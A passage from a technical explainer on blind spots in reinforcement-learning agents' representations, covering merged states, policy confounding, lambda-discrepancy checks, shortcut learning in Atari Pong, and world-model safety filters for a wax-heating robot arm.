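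The agent merges the two cells because always moving right earns the same from both. A strict overseer would object to moving right in the top corridor, which gives up 4.3 points, but a lenient one would object only once the agent started moving up.

### How a policy change makes the merge harmful

A smaller decision problem from Delgrange and colleagues shows how that can happen. From the first state, the agent reaches state s₂ with probability 1 − ε and state s₃ with probability ε, where ε is less than 1/4. Its encoder merges s₂ and s₃. The current policy almost always takes action a₁, which makes the values of the two states nearly identical. The other action, a₂, earns 2 points in s₂ and −2/ε in s₃. If the agent switched to a₂ in the merged state, its average reward would be

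(1 − ε) × 2 + ε × (−2/ε) = −2ε.

With ε = 0.1, the agent would gain 2 points nine times out of ten and lose 20 points the tenth time, for an average of −0.2. If s₃ were rarer, the penalty would be larger, so the average would stay below zero.

The agent learns about a₂ only by exploring with occasional random actions. Suppose it has tried a₂ five times. With probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, all five attempts were in s₂ and earned a reward of 2. In that case, an update on these data makes the agent prefer a₂ in the merged state, so it takes a₂ in s₃ as well. The update does not change the encoder, but an audit of the old policy would have shown the merge to be harmless. A blind-spot check therefore has to be repeated whenever the policy changes.

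Once the agent has received the penalty often enough, it will return to a₁. It cannot follow the best policy, a₂ in s₂ and a₁ in s₃, until the encoder separates the two states.

### What DeepSPI guarantees

DeepSPI trains the encoder together with a world model, a network that predicts the reward and the next embedding from the current embedding and the action. The reward loss is the average absolute difference between the actual and predicted rewards. The transition loss is the average Wasserstein distance between the actual and predicted distributions of the next embedding.

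The theorem on representations in Delgrange and colleagues concerns what happens when the policy changes. Suppose that both losses are small over the situations that the old policy visits, and that the update multiplies the probability of any action by less than 1/γ. Then, with high probability, any two states satisfy

|V(s₁) − V(s₂)| ≤ K × (distance between their embeddings) + a tolerance,

where V is the value of a state under the new policy and K is a constant that depends on how smoothly the world model's predictions vary. If the values of two states differ by more than the tolerance, their embeddings therefore have to be some distance apart. The smaller the losses, the higher the probability that this holds. The theorem also requires the world model to be smooth enough and γ to exceed 1/2.

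In the pixel maze, the reward loss pushes the encoder to separate the starred cells. If the encoder merges them, the world model has to predict a single reward for moving up. The prediction with the smallest average error is 5.3, which is right in the top corridor and wrong by 52.6 points in the bottom one. The average error is then about 10.5 each time the agent tries to move up, and separate embeddings remove it. The transition loss alone does not push the encoder to separate the cells, because the world model can still predict the next embedding perfectly when the encoder merges the corridors cell by cell.

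The guarantee is weaker for rarely visited states, because both losses are averages over visited situations and the theorem's "high probability" is defined over the same visits. If the agent entered the bottom corridor once in 10,000 episodes and the penalty stayed at 47.3, the merge would add only about 0.005 to the average error per attempt to move up. The theorem could then hold for nearly all visits but fail in the corridor, the only place where the guarantee matters.

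The limit on policy changes is also strict. With γ = 0.99, no action may become more than about 1% more likely in one update. Delgrange and colleagues kept to this limit in the maze, but their main experiments on Atari video games used 10%, which is looser than the theorem allows. DeepSPI still scored higher than PPO overall, but took between three and four times as long to train.

### Habits that discard information

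The PPO agent in the pixel maze never acted on the difference between the starred cells. An agent can also learn to use a distinction and later stop using it. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, attribute this to policy confounding. As an agent settles into a routine, its policy creates correlations that make some information redundant, and the network learns to ignore that information. The agent then fails when something pushes it off its usual path.

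The main example is the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. It gains 1 point for reaching the right goal, loses 1 for reaching the wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each step. The agent always sees its location but sees the signal only at the start, so its network receives the last ten observations as memory.

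Several equally short routes lead to each goal. If the agent always takes the upper route after a green signal and the lower one after a purple signal, its location reveals which signal it saw, and it can forget the signal without losing any reward. Suau and colleagues define the problem by comparing the predictions a representation supports on the agent's usual routes with those it supports across all the states it groups together. On the usual routes, arriving at the green goal always brings a reward of 1. If someone placed the agent there regardless of the signal, the reward could be 1 or −1. The representation is confounded when the two predictions differ in this way.

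The test for this was to train agents in the ordinary maze and evaluate them in a version with ice in the middle, where an agent on the upper route slides to the lower one and vice versa. The PPO agents at first improved in both versions. As they committed to fixed routes, their performance fell on the ice but stayed high in the ordinary maze.

To make a contrast pair, the researchers then switched the signal in the agent's memory from green to purple and left everything else unchanged. They measured how much the action probabilities changed. At the start of training, the switch had almost no effect. After 10,000 steps, it had a strong effect in the top right of the maze, where the agent has to choose a goal. By 100,000 steps, that effect had disappeared, and the signal mattered only for the first move. Because the test compares actions, it cannot show whether the encoder dropped the signal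 or later layers stopped using it.

More varied experience helped. DQN, an algorithm that learns from a store of past experience, performed well on the ice when it kept its last 100,000 steps, which came from many different policies. When it kept only 10,000 steps, its performance declined too. Replacing 20% of a PPO agent's actions with random ones also prevented the decline in this maze, but not in another maze, Key2Door.

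*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) examines a more specific remedy using Key2Door, in which an agent collects a key at the left end of a corridor and carries it to a door at the right end. The agent observes its location and whether it has the key. In training it always passes the key on its way to the door, so its location alone predicts that it has the key. In the altered version it starts next to the door without the key, and an agent that relies on location walks straight to the door.

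PPO normally updates the policy using an action's advantage, which is its value minus the average value of the state. Suppose the agent's representation contains only its location, and the agent picks the best action 90% of the time. It then has the key on about 99.9% of its visits to the location next to the door. Moving right there is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it. If training uses these raw values, nearly every visit makes moving right more likely, and the rare visits without the key don't counteract this because a value of 0 produces no update. The corresponding advantages are 0.006 and −0.994. If training uses these instead, visits with the key hardly change the policy, while visits without it push strongly against moving right, which favors using the information about the key.

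In all three mazes that Suau tested, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the ordinary and the altered versions, while those trained on raw values failed in the altered ones. But most implementations of PPO normalise the advantages by rescaling them within each batch of data. Normalisation removed the benefit, and Suau suspects that it explains PPO's failures in the 2023 experiments. The PPO agent in the pixel maze used the default settings of a standard library, which normalise advantages, so that experiment would be worth repeating without normalisation.

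The advantage can only give more weight to visits that occur. Once a policy is nearly deterministic, the agent may never stand next to the door without the key, and then reweighting its data cannot reveal the mistake. Suau therefore claims that advantages reduce policy confounding but does not guarantee that they prevent it.

### Comparing two estimates of the same value

The test with the switched signal requires someone to suspect that the signal matters. In *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024) propose a check that compares value estimates from two standard methods. It requires no such suspicion, no labels and no list of true states.

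An agent using full returns plays many episodes to the end and averages the total reward that followed each observation. An agent using one-step prediction adds the immediate reward to its current estimate of the next observation's value, which assumes that the next observation contains everything relevant to the future. The two methods converge to the same values when this assumption holds, but they can disagree when an observation merges states with different futures.

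Allen and colleagues' T-maze has a blue or red starting square, a corridor and a junction. The agent sees only the colour of its current square. All corridor squares look alike, and the junction looks the same whatever the starting colour, but that colour determines which way leads to the reward.

A simplified version shows the disagreement. Suppose the blue and red starts are equally frequent and both lead through one merged corridor. Blue ends in a reward of 1 and red in a reward of −1, with no discounting.

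| Observation | Full returns | One-step prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blue start | 1 | 0 |
| Red start | −1 | 0 |
| Corridor | 0 | 0 |

Every episode from the blue start ends with a reward of 1, so full returns give it a value of 1. With one-step prediction, the corridor has a value of 0, because half of all passages through it end with 1 and half with −1. The blue start brings no immediate reward and leads to the corridor, so its value is also 0. In the original T-maze, where the rewards are 4 and −0.1, an agent that always goes up at the junction estimates the blue start's value as 4 with full returns and 1.95 with one-step prediction.

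The estimates disagree at the two starts, which the agent can tell apart, but agree in the corridor, where the merge is. A large discrepancy therefore signals a merge somewhere later in the episode, but finding the exact place takes further work.

The method is named after λ, a parameter that blends the two estimates. One-step prediction corresponds to λ = 0 and full returns to λ = 1. If the corridor in the example has k squares, the estimate for the blue start is λᵏ. With λ = 0.95, that is 0.77 for a corridor of five squares but only 0.08 for one of fifty, so a value of λ that works for a short corridor can fail almost completely on a long one. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a different problem, in which the extra penalty from learning from predictions hardly changed up to λ = 0.95 and vanished by 0.99. Whether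 a given λ was safe depended on the length of the environment's memory.

The discrepancy also depends on the policy, because actions determine which rewards the agent meets. Allen and colleagues prove that if any policy produces a discrepancy between two given values of λ, almost all policies do. The exceptions form a set of measure zero, so a policy drawn at random has probability zero of being one. The proof uses the same property of real-analytic functions as the proof for language-model embeddings. They also prove that the discrepancy is exactly zero if every observation comes from only one true state.

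The exceptions matter for trained agents, because deterministic policies form a set of measure zero. Suppose the pixel maze's encoder merges only the two starred cells. For an agent that always moves right, both methods give the same values in the cells just before the stars, because both starred cells earn 1. If the agent instead moves up 1% of the time, the estimates differ by about 0.1 in the top corridor and 0.4 in the bottom one. The check should therefore run on a policy with some randomness added. This is easy in a simulator, but in the real world a random action at the wrong moment may cause the kind of accident the check is meant to prevent.

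Allen and colleagues also used the discrepancy to train agents. They started with a PPO agent whose recurrent network carries a memory from step to step. They added two value estimates with different settings of λ and trained the memory to reduce the difference between them. They tested the agent on versions of Battleship and Pac-Man and on two sizes of a task in which a robot collects rock samples using noisy sensors. Over 30 runs per method, agents with this extra objective did better than the same agents without it in all four tasks. In the larger rock task, the agents without it learned only to leave immediately for a reward of 10, while the agents with it learned to do better. The best settings of λ were close to 0 and 1.

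### Merges that leave the estimates equal

By the theorem, almost all policies reveal a merge if any policy does, but in some environments none does. In Parity Check, an example from Allen and colleagues, the agent sees two colours in turn, first red or blue and then pink or cyan, and arrives at a white junction. Going up is right if the colours belong together (red with pink, or blue with cyan), and going down is right otherwise. All four combinations are equally likely, so given either colour alone, up and down are equally likely to be right. Both methods therefore give every observation an expected return of zero, even though the agent needs to remember both colours to succeed.

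Adding a small random memory, such as one bit that changes haphazardly with what the agent sees, almost always breaks the symmetry and produces a discrepancy. Slightly changing the starting-state probabilities does the same, so Allen and colleagues expect such symmetry to be rare.

A more common problem for blind-spot detection is that a merge can look like randomness in the environment. Suppose the agent in the stripped-down T-maze merges the two starts as well as the corridor. Both methods then value the start at 0, so the discrepancy disappears even though the agent now distinguishes fewer states. Allen and colleagues prove a related general result. If the merged states always occur in the same proportions, whatever the agent did or saw earlier, the environment is equivalent to one with some random outcomes and no merged states.

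The ambulance can fall into this category. If 1% of white vehicles are ambulances on every street and at every hour, nothing the car registered earlier helps predict whether the next white vehicle is an ambulance. The penalty of 50 for driving on then looks like a random event with a 1% chance, and the two estimates agree. If ambulances are more common near hospitals and the car's embedding registers hospitals, a discrepancy can appear. The check can therefore find a merge only when something the agent registered earlier predicts which of the merged states it will reach.

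A discrepancy can also appear without a merge. The theorems concern converged estimates, but during training two value networks may disagree simply because one has learned less.

### Distinctions that never affect the reward

Both estimates predict future reward, so neither reflects a difference that doesn't affect reward. Suppose a cleaning robot works in a house laid out like the stripped-down T-maze. The merged corridor leads to an empty bedroom if the robot came from one hallway, and to a bedroom where a baby is asleep if it came from the other. The robot earns 1 point for vacuuming either room, so full returns and one-step prediction both give the two hallways and the corridor a value of 1. The discrepancy is zero for every policy and every pair of λ values, even though the parents would not want the robot to vacuum the room where the baby is sleeping.

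The random memory that solves Parity Check does not help in the house. In Parity Check, the true states have different values that cancel out when averaged, and splitting the observation undoes the cancellation. In the house, the values are equal before any averaging, so every split produces groups with the same value. Allen and colleagues' formula multiplies the reward by the difference between the two predictions of where the agent will go, so the result is zero if the reward is the same wherever those predictions differ.

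The other methods in this section have the same limitation. The theorem of Delgrange and colleagues separates only states with different values, and an encoder can merge the two routes through the house and still bring both of its losses to zero. The advantage of vacuuming is the same in both rooms, so it does not train the network to detect the baby. Bisimulation also allows this merge, just as it merges ambulances with white cars when the simulator has no penalty.

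If the reward included what the parents care about, the discrepancy would appear. With a penalty of 10 for waking the baby, full returns give the hallways values of 1 and −9, while one-step prediction gives both −4, a discrepancy of 5 in each. But whoever adds the penalty has to know about the problem already.

A less demanding option is to run the same comparison on a quantity other than reward. The algebra holds for any number that depends on the state and the action, such as the loudness recorded by the robot's microphone. If the baby cries when the vacuum starts, predictions of future loudness from full episodes and from single steps will disagree in the hallways, even if nobody thought of babies in advance. Someone still has to choose the quantity, and loudness won't reveal a baby who sleeps through the noise. Comparing predictions of every pixel in the camera image would detect more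 differences, but it would flag irrelevant ones, such as the colour of the bedroom curtains, along with the cot.

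## Atari agents that follow the wrong object

Researchers designed the mazes to contain merges. They found a similar but unplanned failure in the Atari game Pong, a standard test for deep reinforcement learning.

In Pong, the agent controls the right paddle and the game controls the left one, and they hit a ball back and forth. The first side to reach 21 points wins, and the agent's score is its own points minus the opponent's. The game moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle is almost always level with the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle over 100,000 frames. An agent can therefore infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle with almost no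 loss of accuracy.

Unlike policy confounding, this shortcut would remain even with more exploration, because the correlation comes from the game's program. Delfosse and colleagues measured that correlation while the agent was playing at random.

### How the shortcut came to light

Delfosse and colleagues found the shortcut using agents called SCoBots, which choose actions in steps that a person can inspect. The first step lists the objects on the screen and their positions. The second computes relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two objects. The third picks an action from these relations, using a decision tree extracted from a small trained network. In Pong, the tree based its choice on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

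To check whether ordinary deep agents did the same, the researchers tested agents trained on normal Pong in a version where the opponent's paddle was invisible but still played. Both the SCoBots and the agents trained on pixels fell to the level of random play. The researchers then trained new SCoBots with the opponent removed from the list of objects. These played well whether or not the opponent's paddle was visible, so the ball and the agent's own paddle are enough to play the game.

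*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already raised a similar suspicion after comparing an opponent that always tracks the ball with one that tracks it only when the ball is approaching. Agents scored better against the first, apparently because they relied on its paddle to locate the ball, which made them unsuitable for matches against people. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) reports that changing the opponent during training made agents more robust.

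### What importance maps had suggested

An importance map colours each part of an image by how much it affects a network's output. For the Pong agents that failed without a visible opponent, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. These highlights are consistent with a sound policy, in which the agent follows the ball, positions its own paddle and aims past the opponent. They are also consistent with an agent that uses the opponent's paddle to locate the ball, because the maps don't show what the agent uses the paddle for.

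Saliency maps of the same game can also look different. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) examined a Pong agent that won over 95% of its games. As the ball approached, the map highlighted little besides the agent's paddle. The researchers concluded that the agent had overfitted to its predictable opponent, which is plausible, but the map alone could not confirm it.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers use saliency maps and found that their explanations were often subjective and impossible to refute. They recommend using a map to suggest a hypothesis, then changing the game to test it. In Pong, if the agent follows the ball, hiding the opponent should do little harm, but this prediction failed.

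### Making the games easier

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test to many games with HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variants of 33 Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari changes values in the console's working memory while the game runs. In the "lazy enemy" variant of Pong, it reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory. Whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, HackAtari overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value, so the opponent's paddle stands still.

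Most of the variants make the game easier or change only its appearance. If an agent fails at an easier version, added difficulty can't be the reason. Earlier tests often used harder versions, where a lower score might reflect only the added difficulty.

The main experiment used 17 games with one to four variants each. It tested six algorithms that learn from pixels: PPO, DQN, three relatives of DQN (C51, i-DQN and MDQN), and IMPALA, which gathers experience in many parallel copies of the game. The agents trained on the original games for 200 million frames and then played the variants without further training. The table shows average scores on the original games and the variants for three of these agents and for people in a separate study.

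| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders: shields move 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
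| Ms. Pac-Man: new maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

The human study used one variant from each of 15 games. Bowling is hard to interpret because random play outscored most trained agents. In the other 14 games, DQN lost more than half its margin over random play in 13, PPO, i-DQN and MDQN in 12 each, and IMPALA in 9. Some scores rose, such as IMPALA's in StarGunner, which went from about 167,000 to 878,000 when the flying enemies stopped moving.

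IMPALA was the most robust of the pixel-based agents, but the reason is unclear. In Pong, it may have relied less on the shortcut, since it was a weaker player in the original game.

A large drop does not always indicate a blind spot. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top of the screen and rescue a baby kangaroo, but Delfosse and colleagues found that punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. An agent that has learned only to punch monkeys has no way to score once they are gone, even if its embedding represents the ladders and the baby perfectly. Such an agent needs different rewards or more training rather than a better encoder.

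The Freeway result is closer to a true blind spot. The player guides a chicken across a busy road, and stationary cars make this trivial. PPO scored 39 when the cars stopped at the edge of the screen but only 8 when some stopped elsewhere. The agent may be waiting for nearby cars to pass, even when they are not moving. It receives the last four frames, so it has the information to tell a parked car from a moving one.

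### Are the altered screens just unfamiliar?

Blüml and colleagues compared the agents with people partly to address the objection that the agents fail because they have never seen such screens, which would reveal nothing about shortcuts. They recruited 160 participants online and kept the data of 128, about eight or nine per game. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played 15 scored minutes of the original followed by 15 of the variant. Average scores rose from the original to the variant in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in BankHeist, where the variant adds police cars, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man.

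The study is good evidence that most of the variants are no harder than the originals. It says less about unfamiliarity, because the people had several advantages:

- They always played the variant last, after more practice.
- They could adapt during the 15 minutes, while the agents could not learn anything new.
- The instructions described the change. For Freeway, they stated that all cars were stopped.
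- As beginners, they had plenty of room to improve. In Pong they still lost heavily, and the uncertainty ranges for the two versions overlap widely.

People also have a lifetime of experience with objects that change colour or stop moving. The PPO agents received greyscale images, in which a recoloured paddle may stand out much less than it does to a person.

PPO's score in Breakout went from 391 to 413 when all the blocks turned red, but fell to 4 when the paddle and ball turned red. Both screens were new to the agent, so novelty alone cannot explain the collapse.

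In Pong, it is harder to tell whether an agent fails because it follows the opponent's paddle or because the situation is new. Training almost never shows the ball and the opponent's paddle at different heights, so any test that does so is also unfamiliar to the agent. If the ball is high and the opponent's paddle is low, an agent that relies on the shortcut should move down, while one that is merely confused should move erratically. Blüml and colleagues report only total scores, which don't show how the agent moved. The decision tree confirms the shortcut for SCoBots, but for the pixel-based agents it is only the most likely explanation.

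### Does the embedding contain the ball?

The ball is visible on the screen, so of the three places where a distinction can be lost, only the encoder or the policy could be responsible. The agent misses the ball in either case, so game scores cannot show which one it is.

Probes could separate the two cases, but there is little evidence so far. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) used the console's memory to label quantities such as the ball's position in 22 games. Linear probes recovered these quantities poorly from trained PPO agents, a result that the paper calls preliminary. By contrast, *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) found that linear probes recovered the ball's position in Pong almost perfectly from two world models, with an R² (the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for) of 0.97 and 0.98. Unlike a policy, which only has to score points,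 a world model has to predict where the ball will appear next.

The shortcut can also make probe results misleading. Because the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of 99.6%, a probe that uses only the paddle's height would predict the ball's height with an R² of about 0.99. A high score on ordinary Pong frames therefore does not show that an embedding contains the ball's height. Testing for that requires frames from the lazy-enemy variant, where the two heights differ.

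### Agents that receive a list of objects

SCoBots take a list of named features as input, as the first blind-spot method did. Across the HackAtari variants, their overall score fell by 20%, the smallest drop of any agent. Colour changes hardly affected object-based agents. In lazy-enemy Pong, two agents that received masks showing where objects were scored 12, compared with −15 for PPO on pixels. But object-based agents still did badly on many gameplay changes, and all of them scored 0 in Kangaroo without the monkeys and coconuts.

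A policy that receives a list of objects may still use the wrong ones. The first SCoBots had the ball on their list but followed the opponent's paddle. Researchers could see this mistake in the decision tree and fix it by deleting the opponent from the list. The opponent would be harder to remove from a learned embedding.

How the list describes positions also matters. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) compared positions measured from a corner of the screen with positions measured from a chosen object, usually the player. They tested agents on HackAtari variants of ten games and on versions with the whole picture shifted.

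| Agent | Loss on HackAtari variants | Loss when the picture shifts |
|---|---|---|
| PPO on pixels | 7% | 88% |
| Simple network, positions from the corner | 62% | 44% |
| Simple network, positions from the player | 7% | 5% |
| Transformer, positions from the corner | 30% | 50% |
| Transformer, positions from the player | 4% | about 1% |

Relative positions help because a prize just to the right of the player has the same description anywhere on the screen, so the agent has to learn each response only once. Relative positions would not prevent the Pong shortcut, though, since the distance between the two paddles is also a relative position. Someone also has to choose the reference object. In a game of tag that the researchers built, the transformer made 22.4 catches per episode with positions measured from the player, but only 0.7 with positions measured from an irrelevant moving object.

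The 7% loss for PPO on pixels looks surprisingly small next to the collapses reported in 2025, but the two studies used different games, variants and measures of loss. For the human study, Blüml and colleagues also deliberately chose variants on which most agents did badly. Their results show that severe failures exist in many games, but not how often an arbitrary change will cause one.

In *JAXtari*, an overlapping group of researchers (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrote Atari games from scratch, which allows changes that memory editing cannot make, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rewritten games also lost points on most of the variants, including simplified ones. The researchers caution that some changes alter the goal or the best strategy, so each variant needs checking before a lower score counts as evidence of a shortcut.

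## A cooking robot whose camera cannot show heat

Unlike the screen in Pong, a robot's camera may not record the quantity that matters. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies this problem with a robot arm that holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and has to lift the pan before the wax overheats. A colour camera shows whether the wax has melted but not how hot it is, while an infrared camera shows the temperature directly. By adding or removing the infrared camera, the researchers could control whether the robot received information about the hazard. A later revision of the paper adds an experiment in which the robot pours rice from a bottle.

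### How a learned safety filter works

The wax robot's state is an embedding z from a world model called Dreamer. An encoder computes z from the current image and a memory of earlier images and actions, and a second network predicts the next embedding from z and an action. A decoder reconstructs images from the embeddings, and training penalises reconstruction errors, so the embedding tends to retain what the images show. Kim and colleagues also trained a failure classifier ℓ(z) on labelled examples to output positive values for safe situations and negative values for unsafe ones.

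A safety filter checks each action that the robot's ordinary policy proposes and replaces it with a fallback action if the risk is too high. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) developed filters that do this entirely with a world model's embeddings. Checking only the present moment is not enough, because wax can be at a safe temperature now and overheat a few seconds later. The filter therefore learns a value V, which, apart from a discount factor, satisfies

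V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)},

where z′ is the predicted next embedding after action a. V(z) is the lowest safety score that the robot will pass through if it acts as safely as it can from now on. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable. If the ordinary action leads to an embedding whose value is above a small margin (0.3 for the wax), the filter lets it through. Otherwise, the robot takes the fallback action, the one that keeps V highest.

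The filter learns V and the fallback policy from the world model's predictions, so training doesn't require the robot to overheat more wax. But the filter cannot respond differently to hot and warm wax if they have the same embedding.

### Known and unknown unknowns

Traditional control engineering starts with a list of variables, such as position, speed and temperature. Temperature is on the list even if the robot has no thermometer, and a program called a state estimator maintains a best guess of its value and a margin of error. Kim and colleagues call such a variable a known unknown. When the margin of error grows, the controller can stay further from the limit.

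A world model has no such list. If temperature leaves little trace in the training images, the embedding may never represent it. Temperature is then an unknown unknown, so there is no margin of error to widen. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses the model's general uncertainty to guard against situations unlike the training data, but a pan on a hotplate resembles the wax robot's training data, just as a white car resembles the self-driving car's.

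Kim and colleagues distinguish two kinds of missing information. In an estimation gap, the observations do not reveal whether the situation is unsafe now, as with the temperature of the wax. In a prediction gap, a failure is obvious once it happens, but the earlier observations do not show that it is coming. For example, rice spilled on the table is easy to see, but an opaque bottle hides whether it holds any rice.

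### The pan of wax

The researchers steered the arm by remote control to record 180 trajectories, some safe and some unsafe. They used 140 for training and 40 for evaluation. They counted a moment as unsafe if the average brightness of the wax in the infrared image exceeded 0.75, which corresponds to about 72°C (the first version of the paper gives 77°C). In the final tests, the ordinary policy kept the pan over the hotplate, so the wax would overheat unless the filter lifted the pan.

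The filter with both cameras lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the filter with only the colour camera lifted it in 3 of 20 (15%). Even with so few trials, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the colour-only filter's lift rate is 4% to 39%.

The colour-only filter's problem was its fallback action, not simply late intervention. It intervened at an average infrared brightness of 0.59, below the limit of 0.75, although the timing varied widely. When Kim and colleagues gave the colour-only world model a recorded sequence of actions that lifts the pan, it correctly predicted images of a rising pan but classified the outcome as a failure. Learning from such predictions gives a filter no basis for preferring to lift the pan.

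A simulated vehicle shows a more extreme version of this problem. The vehicle heats up while it is on a hot plate and fails if it gets too hot, but colour images show the damage only after it has left the plate. When the vehicle starts cool and stationary on the plate, a policy trained on infrared images drives it off in time, while one trained on colour images leaves it there. The colour training images show burnt vehicles only outside the plate, so the policy learns to prevent visible damage rather than the failure itself.

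### How much an image reveals about a hazard

Kim and colleagues wanted to detect such a gap before anyone deploys the filter. Their diagnostic estimates the mutual information between an observation X and a safety label Y, which is either safe or unsafe. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the uncertainty about the label without an image. If a share p of moments is unsafe, this is the entropy H(Y) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).
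2. Subtract the average uncertainty that remains once the image is known. The result is the mutual information, I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).
3. Replace H(Y|X), which nobody can calculate directly, with the average error of a probe. The probe's error is the cross-entropy H(P,Q), where P stands for the true probabilities of the label given the image and Q for the probe's estimates. It equals H(Y|X) plus the divergence between P and Q, which is never negative. Therefore I(Y;X) ≥ H(Y) − H(P,Q).
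4. Divide this lower bound by H(Y). A score of 0 means that the probe found nothing useful in the image, and a score of 1 means that it removed all uncertainty about the label.

The probe is a linear model that takes the embedding of a single image as input. An overconfident probe has a needlessly high cross-entropy, which weakens the bound. Kim and colleagues therefore calibrated it by dividing its raw outputs by a constant fitted on separate data, so that, for example, the label is "unsafe" in about 80% of the cases where the probe predicts an 80% risk.

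| Measure | Colour | Infrared | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax: normalised information | 0.221 | 0.801 | 0.853 |
| Wax: accuracy | 0.870 | 0.969 | 0.979 |
| Simulated vehicle: normalised information | 0.182 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Simulated vehicle: accuracy | 0.864 | 0.982 | 0.981 |

Accuracy alone is misleading here, as it was with the rare ambulances, because it makes the colour camera look almost as good as the infrared camera. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 moments are unsafe, so H(Y) is 0.469 bits. The colour images show melted wax in 300 moments, of which 90 are unsafe, and solid wax in 700, of which 10 are unsafe. "Safe" is the likelier answer in both groups, so the most accurate classifier always answers "safe" and is right 90% of the time, just as it would be without a camera.

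The images do contain some information, because the risk is 30% when the wax has melted and only 1.4% when it is solid. The remaining uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.881 + 0.7 × 0.108 = 0.340 bits, which gives a normalised information of (0.469 − 0.340)/0.469, or 0.28. If an infrared camera flags 100 moments, 95 of them correctly, and misses the other 5 unsafe ones, the normalised information rises from 0.28 to 0.84, although accuracy rises only from 90% to 99%.

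The real data resemble this example. About 10% of the moments in the wax evaluation were unsafe, so the colour probe's 87% accuracy is no better than the roughly 90% a classifier would get by labelling every moment "safe".

Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on safe moments and on unsafe ones, also corrects for rarity. For the simulated vehicle it was 0.74 with colour and 0.97 with infrared. Kim and colleagues prefer mutual information because it shows a larger gap between the two cameras. The gap is larger partly because the scales differ, since a useless probe scores 0.5 on balanced accuracy and 0 on normalised mutual information.

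The wax scores are also rough. The researchers used 32 of the 40 held-out trajectories to train the probe, 4 to calibrate it and only 4 to test it. They computed the safety label from the infrared image, so that image determines the label completely and its true score is 1. The estimated lower bound was only 0.801, so the colour images may also contain more information about the label than their estimate of 0.221 indicates.

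### Infrared during training only

A robot with an infrared camera avoids the problem, but not every robot can carry one. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a third world model whose encoder receives only colour images but whose decoder must reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image. The decoder can do this well only if the embedding carries an estimate of temperature. After training, the robot no longer needs the infrared camera.

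The table compares the three world models on the wax task. Kim and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.90 to 1.00 for the three models, treating "safe" as the class to detect. The table shows F1 for the unsafe class, which matters more here, calculated from the same published error rates.

| World model | Normalised information in one image | F1 for unsafe moments, present | F1 for unsafe moments, 16 steps ahead | Pan lifted |
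|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 3 of 20 |
| Colour, infrared in training only | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 20 of 20 |
| Colour and infrared | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 20 of 20 |

Infrared training raised the lift rate from 15% to 100%, but the score for a single image stayed low, at 0.15. The improvement probably comes from the world model's memory and predictions, because wax heats up while it is over the plate and cools when the pan is lifted. The diagnostic scores one image at a time, so it measures neither memory nor predictions. A low score indicates a weakness in the camera, but the robot may still be able to act safely.

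The third filter, which had infrared only in training, usually intervened earlier than the filter with both cameras, which acted just before the limit. The temperatures at which it intervened also varied widely. It had learned that lifting makes the wax safer, but it could not detect when lifting was necessary. In a kitchen, a robot with this filter would protect the food but often take it off the heat too soon.

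Other work suggests that this kind of training can help more widely. In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues trained a policy without touch to imitate one with touch sensors. On four real tasks, such as inserting a USB plug, its average success rate rose from 50% to 72.5%, close to the 76.25% of the policy with touch. The review *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes consistent improvements when policies have to predict touch during training, which adds no computation afterwards.

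However, the remaining sensors must contain some trace of the missing quantity. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, trained world models on a simulated finger that pushes objects of identical appearance but different stiffness. When a model received only images but had to predict touch, a linear probe recovered stiffness from its embedding with an R² of 0.43. When a model received touch as an input but did not have to predict it, the R² was about zero. Adding a sensor therefore doesn't guarantee that the embedding will retain the sensor's information.

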